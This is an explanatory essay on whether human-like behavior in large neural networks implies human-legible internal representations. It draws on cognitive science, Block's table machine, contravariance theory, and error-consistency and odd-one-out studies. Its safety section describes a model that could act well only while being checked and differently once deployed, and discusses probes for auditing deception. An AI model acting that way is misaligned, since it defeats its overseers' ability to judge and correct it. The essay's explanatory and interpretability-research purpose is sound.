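# Whether human-like behavior at scale implies human-legible internal representations

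## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial neural networks are the learning programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. A network may talk, choose and make mistakes much as people do. The question is whether this human-like behavior implies human-legible representations, meaning that the network works internally with concepts people would recognize, so that someone who looked inside could tell what it was doing and what it would do next. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have worked on parts of this question for decades. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal activity, have also done so more recently.

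UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (May 2026) describes experiments in which interrogators chatted with a person and a language model (a network that produces text) at the same time. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a character, but in 36% when it was not. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges in Finland reached the right final verdict in 17 of 36 such games. Models follow human judgment less closely. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 cognitive science experiments. On text, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while answers from one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's.

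### Scale, representation and similarity

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer computes its list. Training adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are right. Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that the UC San Diego researchers also tested, has 405 billion parameters.

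A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular input, and their pattern is the network's representation of that input. Reis and La Cava (2025) write in *Towards Integrated Alignment* that the activations for "bicycle" should lie closer to those for "unicycle" than to those for "giraffe". The table shows an invented four-unit layer that meets this expectation. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units.

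| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| unicycle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| giraffe | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Cosine similarity is one common way to measure how close two rows are. It is the sum of the two rows' unit-by-unit products, divided by the product of the rows' lengths, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For bicycle and unicycle, that gives 1.50 / (1.245 × 1.221), or about 0.99. The similarity is 0.24 for bicycle and giraffe, and 0.13 for unicycle and giraffe. Reversing the order of the four units would change every row but none of the three similarities. This is why researchers who compare two systems mostly compare the relations among inputs rather than the raw numbers.

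Representational similarity is how closely two systems agree on which inputs are alike, measured from their internal activity. To compare the invented layer with a person, an experimenter might ask the person to rate how alike each pair of the same three things is. Ratings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would rank the pairs in the same order as the layer does, so the two would agree as far as three items can show. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews this kind of work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It notes that cognitive scientists typically treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from behavior, while neuroscientists record brain activity. The human side of a comparison is therefore often inferred from what people say or do.

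Behavioral similarity is how closely a model's choices, errors and judgments match those of people on the same inputs. Researchers can measure it without access to the internals of either. For example, they could show a model and a group of volunteers a hundred blurred photographs and compare what each calls them. The result depends on which people they compare the model with, because a model can match a group as a whole without matching the individuals in it. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 studies of "digital twins", language models that researchers had given more than 500 of a participant's own survey answers. The twins' answers to further questions correlated with that participant's at only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

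### Features and legibility

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to one kind of input. In the table, the sum of units 1 and 2 is 1.7 for the bicycle, 1.7 for the unicycle and 0.1 for the giraffe, so that combination is a plausible "has wheels" feature. Unit 4 responds a little to every input and has no apparent meaning.

Single units in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this for six image networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. In five of them, 768 activations for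 each small image patch became 7,680 features, with 38 active at a time.

Legibility is the degree to which people can state what an internal representation stands for and use that to predict what the model will do. The definition includes prediction because a name is easy to come up with and may be wrong. Colin and colleagues tested naming and prediction separately. Participants studied pictures that strongly activated a feature, then either described what it stood for or clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. Of the six networks tested, DINOv2 was the one for which participants felt surest of their descriptions, but also the one for which different people's descriptions agreed least and clicks were least accurate. Feeling that one understands a feature is therefore poor evidence of legibility. Even an accurate click does not meet the full definition, which also requires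 predicting what the network will do as a result of the feature's response.

### The chain and the shortcut

The inference from human-like behavior at scale to legible representations has three links:

1. Scale makes behavior more human-like.
2. Human-like behavior comes from human-like representations.
3. People can read human-like representations.

Each link needs its own evidence. Wu and colleagues found that larger and newer models reproduce human judgments better, though this improved much more slowly than the same models' performance in mathematics and coding. The improvement also varies between model families. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human annotators on 500 moral questions. Agreement with the human majority rose from 78.5% for the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters to 85.9% for the one with 27 billion.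 It stayed at 80% between the same two sizes of GaMS, a family of Slovene-centered models based on Gemma.

The link from behavior to representations is the most open to doubt of the three, because different internal processes can produce the same output. Machidon and colleagues found a sign of such a difference. Three leading models matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89% of the questions, but the moral grounds in their explanations differed systematically from the ones people cited. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer.

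Whether human-like representations are easier to interpret depends largely on what "human-like" means. Among the six image networks that Colin and colleagues studied, those whose representations followed the broad categories people use had more interpretable features. Features were no more interpretable in networks that matched human perception in finer detail.

Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. If the first link has a probability of 0.8, and each later link has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones hold, then the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A broken link would remove this reason for expecting a model to be readable, but the model could still be readable.

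Another argument reaches the same conclusion without relying on scale or behavior. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and a network will predict that text better if it tracks the things people write about, such as prices, promises and grudges. Training on human data would then yield readable concepts whether or not the three links hold. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) come close to this position in *The Persona Selection Model* when they write that "human concepts and human ways of thinking appear to be the native language" of AI assistants. They argue that these assistants learn to simulate characters, or personas, from text. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they base the remark partly on their own experience with those models.

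If the shortcut holds, it applies to a small, clumsy model as well as to a large, fluent one. It does not apply to a network that learned without human examples. Marks and colleagues mention networks of this kind, which started from random parameters and reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

### How the properties come apart

Suppose a hospital trains a network to copy the decisions of one triage nurse, who sorts arriving patients by urgency. The network agrees with her on 98 of 100 new patients, and it repeats her habit of underrating people who do not complain. Engineers then study its activations. Every unit's activation changes with every answer on the intake form, and the engineers find no direction that tracks pain, age or blood pressure by itself. They also cannot predict which patients will move up the queue when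 they switch off a group of units. The network behaves like a person, but its internal representations are not human-legible. They might even count as human-like by the measure above, if the network gave similar activations to any two patients whom the nurse would call alike. The engineers would then know which patients the network groups together, but still not what the directions between those patients' activations mean.

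A network can be entirely readable even if it works unlike a person. One example is a small network that identifies the language of a text. It has 676 units, one for each pair of letters from "aa" to "zz", and each unit's activation is the number of times its pair occurs. A table of weights turns these counts into a score for each language. People instead recognize English by its words. The network also makes mistakes no reader would, such as labeling an English sentence as Polish because it lists a dozen Polish surnames. Yet anyone with the weights and some patience can say what each unit stands for and work out the network's answer in advance, including the mistake about the surnames.

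### Why the answer matters for safety

Developers of AI systems want to know what goals training has produced, but good behavior alone does not show this, because different goals can lead to the same behavior. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may have learned the goal of avoiding harm, or the goal of scoring well whenever someone is checking. Both goals lead to refusal during a test, and the model's behavior would differ only once it is deployed and the checking stops. Marks and colleagues describe a deeper ambiguity, in which a helpful assistant could be a role that the underlying network plays to serve its own goals, or the network could have no goals and merely compute what a helpful character would write. They judge that the observations they review do little to show which is true.

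Reis and La Cava explain why behavioral tests can miss such a problem. A model can behave well on the inputs that testers try and badly on others, and a model that responds differently during training than outside it can pass every check its trainers run. They also cite language models that were trained on web data containing misinformation but still matched their uncorrupted counterparts on the benchmarks researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

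Researchers therefore want to check the goals from inside the network. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to recognize a concept, such as deception, from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher needs correctly labeled examples, and so must already have the concept. The network must also represent something close enough to that concept for the classifier to find. Reis and La Cava observe that such methods mostly detect known concepts, and that examining every possible pattern of activation instead becomes vastly harder as systems grow. If a network's internal concepts had no human counterparts, an auditor would have little to search for.

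Marks and colleagues address this worry, that a system might deceive people while its internal states looked nothing like what people mean by deception. They expect audits of current assistants to remain workable. They think dangerous behavior would come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, which the network would represent much as it represents them in the human characters of its training text. Auditors would therefore have many examples for building probes, and the traits might be active in the network when they shaped its behavior. These reasons rely more on the shortcut than on the chain, because they depend on where the concepts came from. They would be weaker if later training gave a model goals and concepts that it had not learned from human text, and Marks and colleagues think a massive increase in such training would create opportunities for that.

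## What a match in behavior can and cannot prove

Very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, a principle called multiple realizability. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with two clocks that look alike and show the same time, although one runs on gears and the other on a microchip. Both can be used to tell the time, but examining the inside of one doesn't show how the other works.

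In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam popularized the idea that physically different systems can share a mental state. He argued that a mammal and an octopus could both be in a state such as hunger, although their nervous systems differ. He was mainly concerned with differences in material, and he thought the two creatures could share the state because their inner workings had the same organization. By that reasoning, a network on silicon chips might have representations like a person's. Anyone who doubts this must also claim that the steps of processing can differ, as well as the material.

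The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Suppose one pupil works out 23 × 14 by adding up fourteen 23s, while another uses long multiplication. Both get 322 and would agree on any other pair of numbers, so they are weakly but not strongly equivalent. An examiner who saw only the answers could not tell their methods apart, but one who timed them could, because 23 × 99 takes the first pupil about seven times as long as 23 × 14 and the second hardly any longer. Most comparisons of models with people record only answers, and only for a sample of inputs, so they do not fully establish even weak equivalence.

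### A machine that answers from a table

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The machine's programmers write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

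This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, so extra questions within the hour would not expose it. Block nonetheless concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity to respond sensibly. Doubting the link from behavior to representations requires only the weaker conclusion that even perfectly human-like conversation does not guarantee that anything inside the speaker resembles what happens in a person.

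The machine is also fairly easy to read. Someone who opened it could look up the conversation so far and see which replies might come next, but would not find any internal concept of a promise or a grudge.

Block imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and behave just as we do. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the mechanisms underlying Martian and human behavior are very different. For example, one kind of mind might draw inferences directly from sentences of its own language, while the other first translates each sentence into an artificial language that displays its logical form, which makes the inferences simpler but adds the work of translation. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent just because they process information differently. The Martians are a better model than the table for the worry that an AI system could be capable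 and behave like a human while using representations that people would have to learn from scratch.

### What size rules out

No real network could be a table with an entry for every possible input. Covering just the 20-word inputs from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, entries. A very large language model has about 10¹² parameters, so each parameter would have to store 10⁶⁸ entries.

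Most of those word strings are gibberish, so this count favors the objection. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense. For single sentences, that leaves only about a thousand entries per parameter. The gap widens again in conversation, because two such sentences in a row can combine in 10³⁰ ways, and the hundred or so in an hour-long test in 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

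Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That answer works for his purpose, but it does not help someone judging an actual model, who can already rule out physically impossible mechanisms. Block also suggests ways to shrink the table. Restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, would still leave about 4 × 10⁵⁸ strings of 20 words. A more realistic option is a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with simple tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by searching each message for key words. If someone mentioned a father, the program might ask what else came to mind about him. A hybrid would only have to converse as well as most people do when they are bored or distracted.

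Modern language models do more than either device. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) contrasts their use of language with a search through prerecorded text, although he denies that they understand what they write. The limit on size supports that contrast, since a model that handles far more inputs than it could store must compute its answers.

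A model too small to store all its answers must compute some of them, but not necessarily as a person would. A computer can add any of the roughly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers without a table of answers, and it does so in binary, which hardly anyone uses for sums. Block gives a more extreme example, a machine that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. Because the machine would reuse the same equations, its size would not have to grow explosively with the length of the conversation. A limit on size therefore still allows a great many unfamiliar algorithms.

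### Whether hard tasks force similar solutions

A system that matches human behavior could use an unfamiliar algorithm, but this may be unlikely. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, countless networks could tell a black square from a white one, but far fewer could recognize a cat in any pose, light or background. If a task has many very different solutions, the features of any one successful system are mostly an accident of its history, whereas if it has only one kind of solution, every successful system must have certain features.

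Cao and Yamins draw their main evidence from vision. Researchers trained networks to recognize objects in photographs and compared the networks' activations with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains. The networks had not been trained on any brain data, yet they modeled the recordings at least as well as models fitted directly to such data. Cao and Yamins write that this would be "a kind of miracle" if the task and the general design of the network were irrelevant to how the brain works. But some of the match does not come from learning the task. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note that even untrained networks of these designs often predict brain activity well above chance, though typically less well than trained ones.

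Yamins and Nayebi also turn the principle into mathematics. They distinguish a loose and a strict way for two networks to match at a given layer. In a loose match, a linear map (a fixed set of weighted sums, plus constants) converts one network's activations into the other's. In a strict match, individual units pair off, so that each responds as its partner does apart from a change of scale. Their first theorem concerns two networks that match loosely at two adjacent layers. It guarantees that

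share of units that pair off in the earlier layer ≥ *m* / *d*

where *d* is the number of units in that layer of the first network and *m* is a measure of how hard the task is. To find *m*, one takes all networks of the same design that perform the task to the required accuracy and asks how few units in that layer any of them can manage with, counting only units whose nonlinear response affects the next layer. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs 700 of them, at least 70% must pair off. If the task needs only 50, the guarantee falls to 5%.

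The reason is the shape of each unit's response. A common kind of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and then its output rises in a straight line, with a kink at the threshold. Linear maps can stretch and mix activations but cannot remove a kink. If the two networks had kinks in different places, they would no longer match loosely at the next layer.

A second theorem applies to networks with no redundant units. If two such networks match loosely at the final layer, they must match strictly at the earlier layers, except at parameter settings that would have zero probability if parameters were spread evenly over all possible values. This comes close to the inference from matching outputs to matching internals, but the theorem's conditions are demanding.

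A model that agrees with most people on most test questions falls far short of a match at the final layer on every input in the task. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version for approximate matches, in which the error can grow by some factor at each step back through the network. If that factor were 2, the error ten steps back could be 1,024 times the error at the final layer, and the guarantee weakens with the square of the error. They have not calculated the factors for real architectures. No one yet knows how close trained networks or brains come to having no redundant units, or whether training steers networks toward the exceptional settings. Yamins and Nayebi think the share of a layer's units that the task requires is often not tiny and may be moderate or high, partly because larger models keep improving, which suggests that at least some of the extra capacity is used. They propose to check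 this by pruning networks and retraining narrower ones.

The theorems also compare solutions to the same task, and it is unclear whether a language model and a person are solving the same one. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, estimate that a child is exposed to at most about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a child at least 30,000 years to hear. Having to learn from so little may be one of the main constraints on how people process language, and GPT-3 did not have it. Kodner and colleagues compare using language models to learn about human language to using airplanes, which don't flap their wings, to learn how birds fly.

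Contravariance is therefore a better reason to expect similar representations in two networks of the same design trained on the same hard problem than in a network and a person. Researchers can measure convergence between networks directly, but the evidence for it is uneven. Yamins and Nayebi call it "somewhat messier" for language models than for vision, because a model's design, training objective and later fine-tuning all affect how well its layers match those of another.

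### From a match to a mechanism

According to Guest and Martin, researchers who compare networks with brains often assume that if a model's output correlates with human behavior or brain activity, the model does what people do. When they find such a correlation, they conclude that the model does what people do. The argument is valid, but its first premise is wrong, as the two clocks show. The converse is defensible, since a model that does what people do will produce output that correlates with theirs. But inferring the mechanism from the correlation would then be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet lawn that it must have rained when someone may have left a sprinkler on. Lin calls the same mistake about language models the "alignment as explanation fallacy".

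A wet lawn is still some evidence of rain, and how strong it is depends on how often sprinklers run. Bayes's rule makes this precise. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a model has a human-like mechanism, and *M* the observation that its behavior matches people's. Then

P(*H* given *M*) = P(*M* given *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*M* given *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*M* given not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

Suppose, for illustration, that before any test a model has a 20% chance of having a human-like mechanism, and that a model with one has a 90% chance of matching human behavior. Suppose also that the model learned by imitating people, which gives it a 60% chance of matching even without the mechanism. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the mechanism, and 180 of those would match. Of the other 800, 480 would match. So 180 of the 660 matching models, or about 27%, would have a human-like mechanism.

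If a model did not learn from human behavior, its chance of matching people without a human-like mechanism might be only 0.05. An example would be a network that learned Go entirely by playing against itself and then made the characteristic blunders of human beginners. Only 40 of the 800 without the mechanism would match, so the mechanism would be present in 180 of the 220 matches, or about 82%.

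| How the model learned | Chance of a match without the mechanism | Probability of the mechanism after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| By imitating people | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Without human behavior | 0.05 | 82% | 3% |

Imitation training weakens behavior as evidence of mechanism because it provides another explanation for the match. In an example from Block, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and appears brilliant against both, but he is copying each one's moves to the other board, so his games are evidence only of the grandmasters' skill. Unlike Jones, a language model has to respond to messages nobody has answered before, but its training also rewarded it for producing what a person would have.

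This does not mean that imitation makes a human-like mechanism less likely. The example starts both models at 20%, but a model that learned from people might warrant a higher starting probability. That increase would be based on what we know about its training, and observing its behavior would add little further support.

More tests of the same kind add less evidence than one might expect, because the training that produced one match would tend to produce the others, so the tests are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, each match for the imitator would multiply the odds of a human-like mechanism by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and five matches would raise its probability from 20% to about 65%. It would be better to test for human behavior that the training data would not have taught, such as susceptibility to an illusion that nobody had described.

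For the imitator, a mismatch is more informative than a match, since it cuts the probability of a human-like mechanism from 20% to 6%. Researchers do not always count failures this way. Guest and Martin mention photographs in which pixel changes too small for a person to notice lead a network to label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers commonly respond that the network needs different training or some further modification, and rarely take the error as evidence that it works unlike a person. They may be right in a given case, but explaining failures this way also weakens the evidence from a match. If a human-like mechanism often fails to produce human-like behavior, its chance of a match is lower than 0.9. If that chance were 0.6, the imitator would be equally likely to match with or without the mechanism, and a match would leave the probability at 20%.

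Guest and Martin warn that probabilistic reasoning is still open to their criticism if its premises are false. Bayes's rule does use the conditional they defend, which runs from mechanism to match. It also requires the probability that other mechanisms would produce the same match, and the fallacy amounts to treating that probability as zero. The rule does not provide this probability, and much of the disagreement about behavioral evidence is about how large it is. Supporters of contravariance have reason to consider it small for a broad match on a hard task, while those who stress imitation have reason to think it is large. One way to estimate it is to build networks that give the same answers but are known to differ internally, and see how often behavioral tests distinguish them.

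### Brains are human-like and hard to read

Even if a model's representations turned out to be human-like, that would not be enough to make them legible. The human brain's representations are human-like by definition, and neuroscientists can read them only in part. Guest and Martin observe that researchers do not yet know, or agree on, what the brain's mechanisms are.

One of the best-understood regions is V1, an early visual area of the cortex. Experiments that began with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that many of its neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Later researchers described these responses with a short formula, the Gabor filter:

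g(*x*, *y*) ∼ exp[−(*x*² + *y*²)/2] × exp[2π*i* *f*(*x* cos θ + *y* sin θ)]

Here *x* and *y* give a position in the image, *f* is the frequency, in cycles per unit of distance, of the stripes the filter responds to, and θ sets their angle. The first factor confines the response to a small patch of the image, and the second describes the stripes. Someone who knows the formula can say what a neuron responds to and predict, without running a simulation, how removing all the filters at one angle would impair edge detection. This is close to legibility as defined earlier.

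A short formula only approximates the responses of V1, the primary visual cortex. Cao and Yamins report that an early layer of a deep network trained to recognize objects predicts those responses substantially better but is much harder to understand. They see "no good reason to expect" a short formula for the parameters of a real biological system, because repeated optimization tends to produce complicated results. Training a network is also repeated optimization, so a network that resembled the brain more closely might be harder to understand than a simple formula that resembled it less.

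Cao and Yamins offer another way to understand a system, through the task it has to perform. On this account, V1 neurons respond as they do because they are an early stage of a system that must recognize objects. Such an explanation can be illuminating even if it does not let anyone say what a particular pattern of activity stands for or what the animal will do next. It is also of limited use for auditing an AI model for hidden goals, because the model may acquire goals that differ from the task its developers set.

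The comparison with brains is limited because brains are hard to read partly for practical reasons. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a living person's neurons at once, and they cannot restore a brain to an earlier state and repeat an experiment. Researchers with access to an artificial network can record every activation, run the same input again and change any unit. They may therefore learn to read networks long before anyone can read a brain, but the reason would be better access, not any resemblance between the two. Some kinds of resemblance may also help, such as the broad human categories that Colin and colleagues linked to more interpretable features.

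## How to measure whether a model behaves like people

The simplest way to compare a model with people is by accuracy, the share of test items answered correctly. Accuracy reveals little about mechanism, because two equally accurate systems can fail on entirely different items. For example, a person and a network might each name 90 of 100 photographs correctly, with the person missing the blurred ones and the network missing animals in unusual surroundings. Stricter measures compare which items the two get wrong or which things they judge to be alike, or test how well the model predicts each choice a person makes.

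### Shared errors

Error consistency is agreement between two observers on which items they get wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check how well two raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Kappa measures their agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If each has 90% accuracy and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. On a test of 100 items, each would make ten errors, three of them on the same items,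 compared with one expected by chance.

Geirhos and his co-authors consider shared errors necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. Systems can give identical answers by different methods, like the two pupils who multiplied 23 by 14. A low kappa is therefore stronger evidence against a shared strategy than a high kappa is for one. Even a low kappa needs to be compared with the kappa between people, because people also disagree about which pictures are hard.

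Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each observer gives, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a network calls it an oven, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong. A gap in accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If one observer gets 90% right and the other 70%, they can agree on at most 80% of items and would agree on 66% by chance, so kappa cannot exceed 0.41. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) suggests that such gaps may partly explain why networks with richer training data score as more human-like.

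### Error consistency from 2020 to 2026

In the 2020 experiments, ten people and a set of image networks named objects in 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. CORnet-S, whose designers had modeled it on the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like ResNet-50's than like people's.

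*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 trials from 90 people. The best models now matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets. But on 12 of the 17 sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly.

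The same study suggests that networks may agree so well with each other because they picked up the same shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to work in the training images. For pictures reduced to edges, kappa was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but learned from the same images, and only 0.10 between two ResNet-50 networks that learned from different images. For silhouettes, the difference was much smaller, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.67. Still, the edge results show that a high kappa can reflect shared training material, which matters for any model that learned from human data.

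Recent models come closer to people on at least one test. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the errors 45 models made in identifying 80 black silhouettes with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. Each answer was a choice among 16 objects. The table gives some results, including those for CLIP, an older network that learned to match images with captions.

| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
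|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those reached the human level of error consistency. The later of the two Opus models was also much less human-like than its predecessor.

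The score of 0.589 does not mean that Opus 4.6 is more human-like than people, because the human figure is an average over pairs, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine combined, the most typical person scored 0.616. With only 80 images, a few different answers would noticeably change any of these scores.

A model's kappa can rise simply because its input pictures lose fine detail. Imagen, a network that generates images, had reached a record kappa of 0.31 on the 2021 tests, and researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made its errors more human-like. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it. When they shrank a CLIP model's input pictures to that size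 and enlarged them again, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures instead raised it to 0.37, a new record.

People in these tests saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and human vision filters out much of the fine detail at such short exposures. Wolff and colleagues found that the most effective blur roughly matches this filter. The better score may therefore reflect a real similarity to people, but the similarity is in what reaches the network, because the network itself had not changed.

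### Judging what is alike

Some tests, such as the odd-one-out task, have no right answer. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The largest collection of these judgments contains about 4.7 million responses to THINGS, a set of 1,854 photographs of recognizable objects. Each choice implies that the other two objects are more alike, so the responses together show which features people weigh when they compare things.

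A network can do the task through its activations. The experimenter computes how similar the activations are for each pair of pictures, and the network's choice is the picture outside the most similar pair. To allow for the variability of human answers, researchers turn the similarities into probabilities:

P(*a* is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / *T*) / [exp(S_ab / *T*) + exp(S_ac / *T*) + exp(S_bc / *T*)]

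Here S_bc is the similarity of pictures *b* and *c*, and the temperature *T* sets how variable the choices are. For the invented layer described earlier, the similarities were 0.99 for bicycle and unicycle, 0.24 for bicycle and giraffe, and 0.13 for unicycle and giraffe. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of being the odd one out is 71% for the giraffe, 16% for the unicycle and 13% for the bicycle. At a temperature of 0.1, the giraffe's probability exceeds 99.9%.

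These probabilities also let researchers score a model on individual choices. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. At a temperature of 0.5, the penalty is 0.34 if the person picked the giraffe and 2.04 if they picked the bicycle. Unlike a count of correct predictions, this measure rewards a model for being unsure where people are divided.

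No model can predict such choices perfectly, since people often disagree. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, an individual's choice matched the most common choice of the others only 67.8% of the time. Matching the majority's choice is easier than matching an individual's, and Athreya and Malladi put the ceiling for matching the majority at 86.3%. The best of their 45 models, GPT-5.5, matched the majority on 56.2% of 500 triplets, while always picking the first picture would have matched it on 39%. Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency on silhouettes but matched the majority on only 40.4% of the triplets, so a model that looks human-like on one task may barely do so on another.

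Even if a network and people often make the same choices, they could base those choices on different features. A person might pick the giraffe as the odd one out because it is alive, while a network might pick it because its photograph has more yellow in it. A triplet such as a giraffe, a gray mouse and a yellow car would distinguish the two, because the odd one out is the car if the choice depends on being alive and the mouse if it depends on color.

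### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often adjust a network before comparing it with people, because it may contain the features people use but weight them differently than people do. The usual method is a linear fit, which replaces each activation with a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer, using the weights that best predict human choices. Fitting can also change the model itself, as with Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments.

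In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether the model that best predicts human judgments after a linear fit also has the representations closest to people's. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments from the THINGS dataset. With the most flexible fit, several models came close to the 67.8% ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the rest. The human data could not settle whether the best predictor was also the closest, because nobody knows which model's representations are closest to people's.

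The researchers therefore created data whose source they knew. They took one of the fitted models, set its temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's, and drew synthetic odd-one-out choices from its probabilities. They then treated these choices as human data, fitted all 20 models to them from scratch, including the source, and checked which best predicted choices about new images. If the procedure worked, the source would predict them best. They repeated this with each model as the source, using 30 random samples at each of 18 dataset sizes.

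With a few thousand choices, the true source was correctly identified less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. At 100,000 choices, which is more than most experiments collect, the rate was still below 50%, and it leveled off below 80% even with 4.2 million. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, it leveled off near 70%. Even identifying only how the source had been trained (with labels, without labels or with captions) succeeded just 73.7% of the time.

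A flexible fit can select the wrong model because it removes many of the differences that would identify the right one. Suppose people compare animals mainly by size. The activations of network A vary mostly with size, while those of network B vary mostly with color and only slightly with size. The fit can stretch B's size signal and shrink its color signal until B makes the same choices as A.

Now suppose the fitted version of B produces the synthetic choices. The experimenter has to refit B from its original state, using a limited number of noisy choices and a procedure that penalizes large changes. B may therefore keep some of its emphasis on color. A needs hardly any adjustment, so it can predict the synthetic choices better than the refitted B does.

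The simulations fit this account. The more the original fit had changed a source model's pattern of similarities, the more easily other models could outpredict it. Source models whose fitted activations varied in many independent directions were also harder to identify. One version of CLIP repeatedly gave the best predictions of data that other models had produced, and its similarities were among the most human-like before any fitting. Giving every model the same number of weights did not improve the results, so the number of weights was not the main problem.

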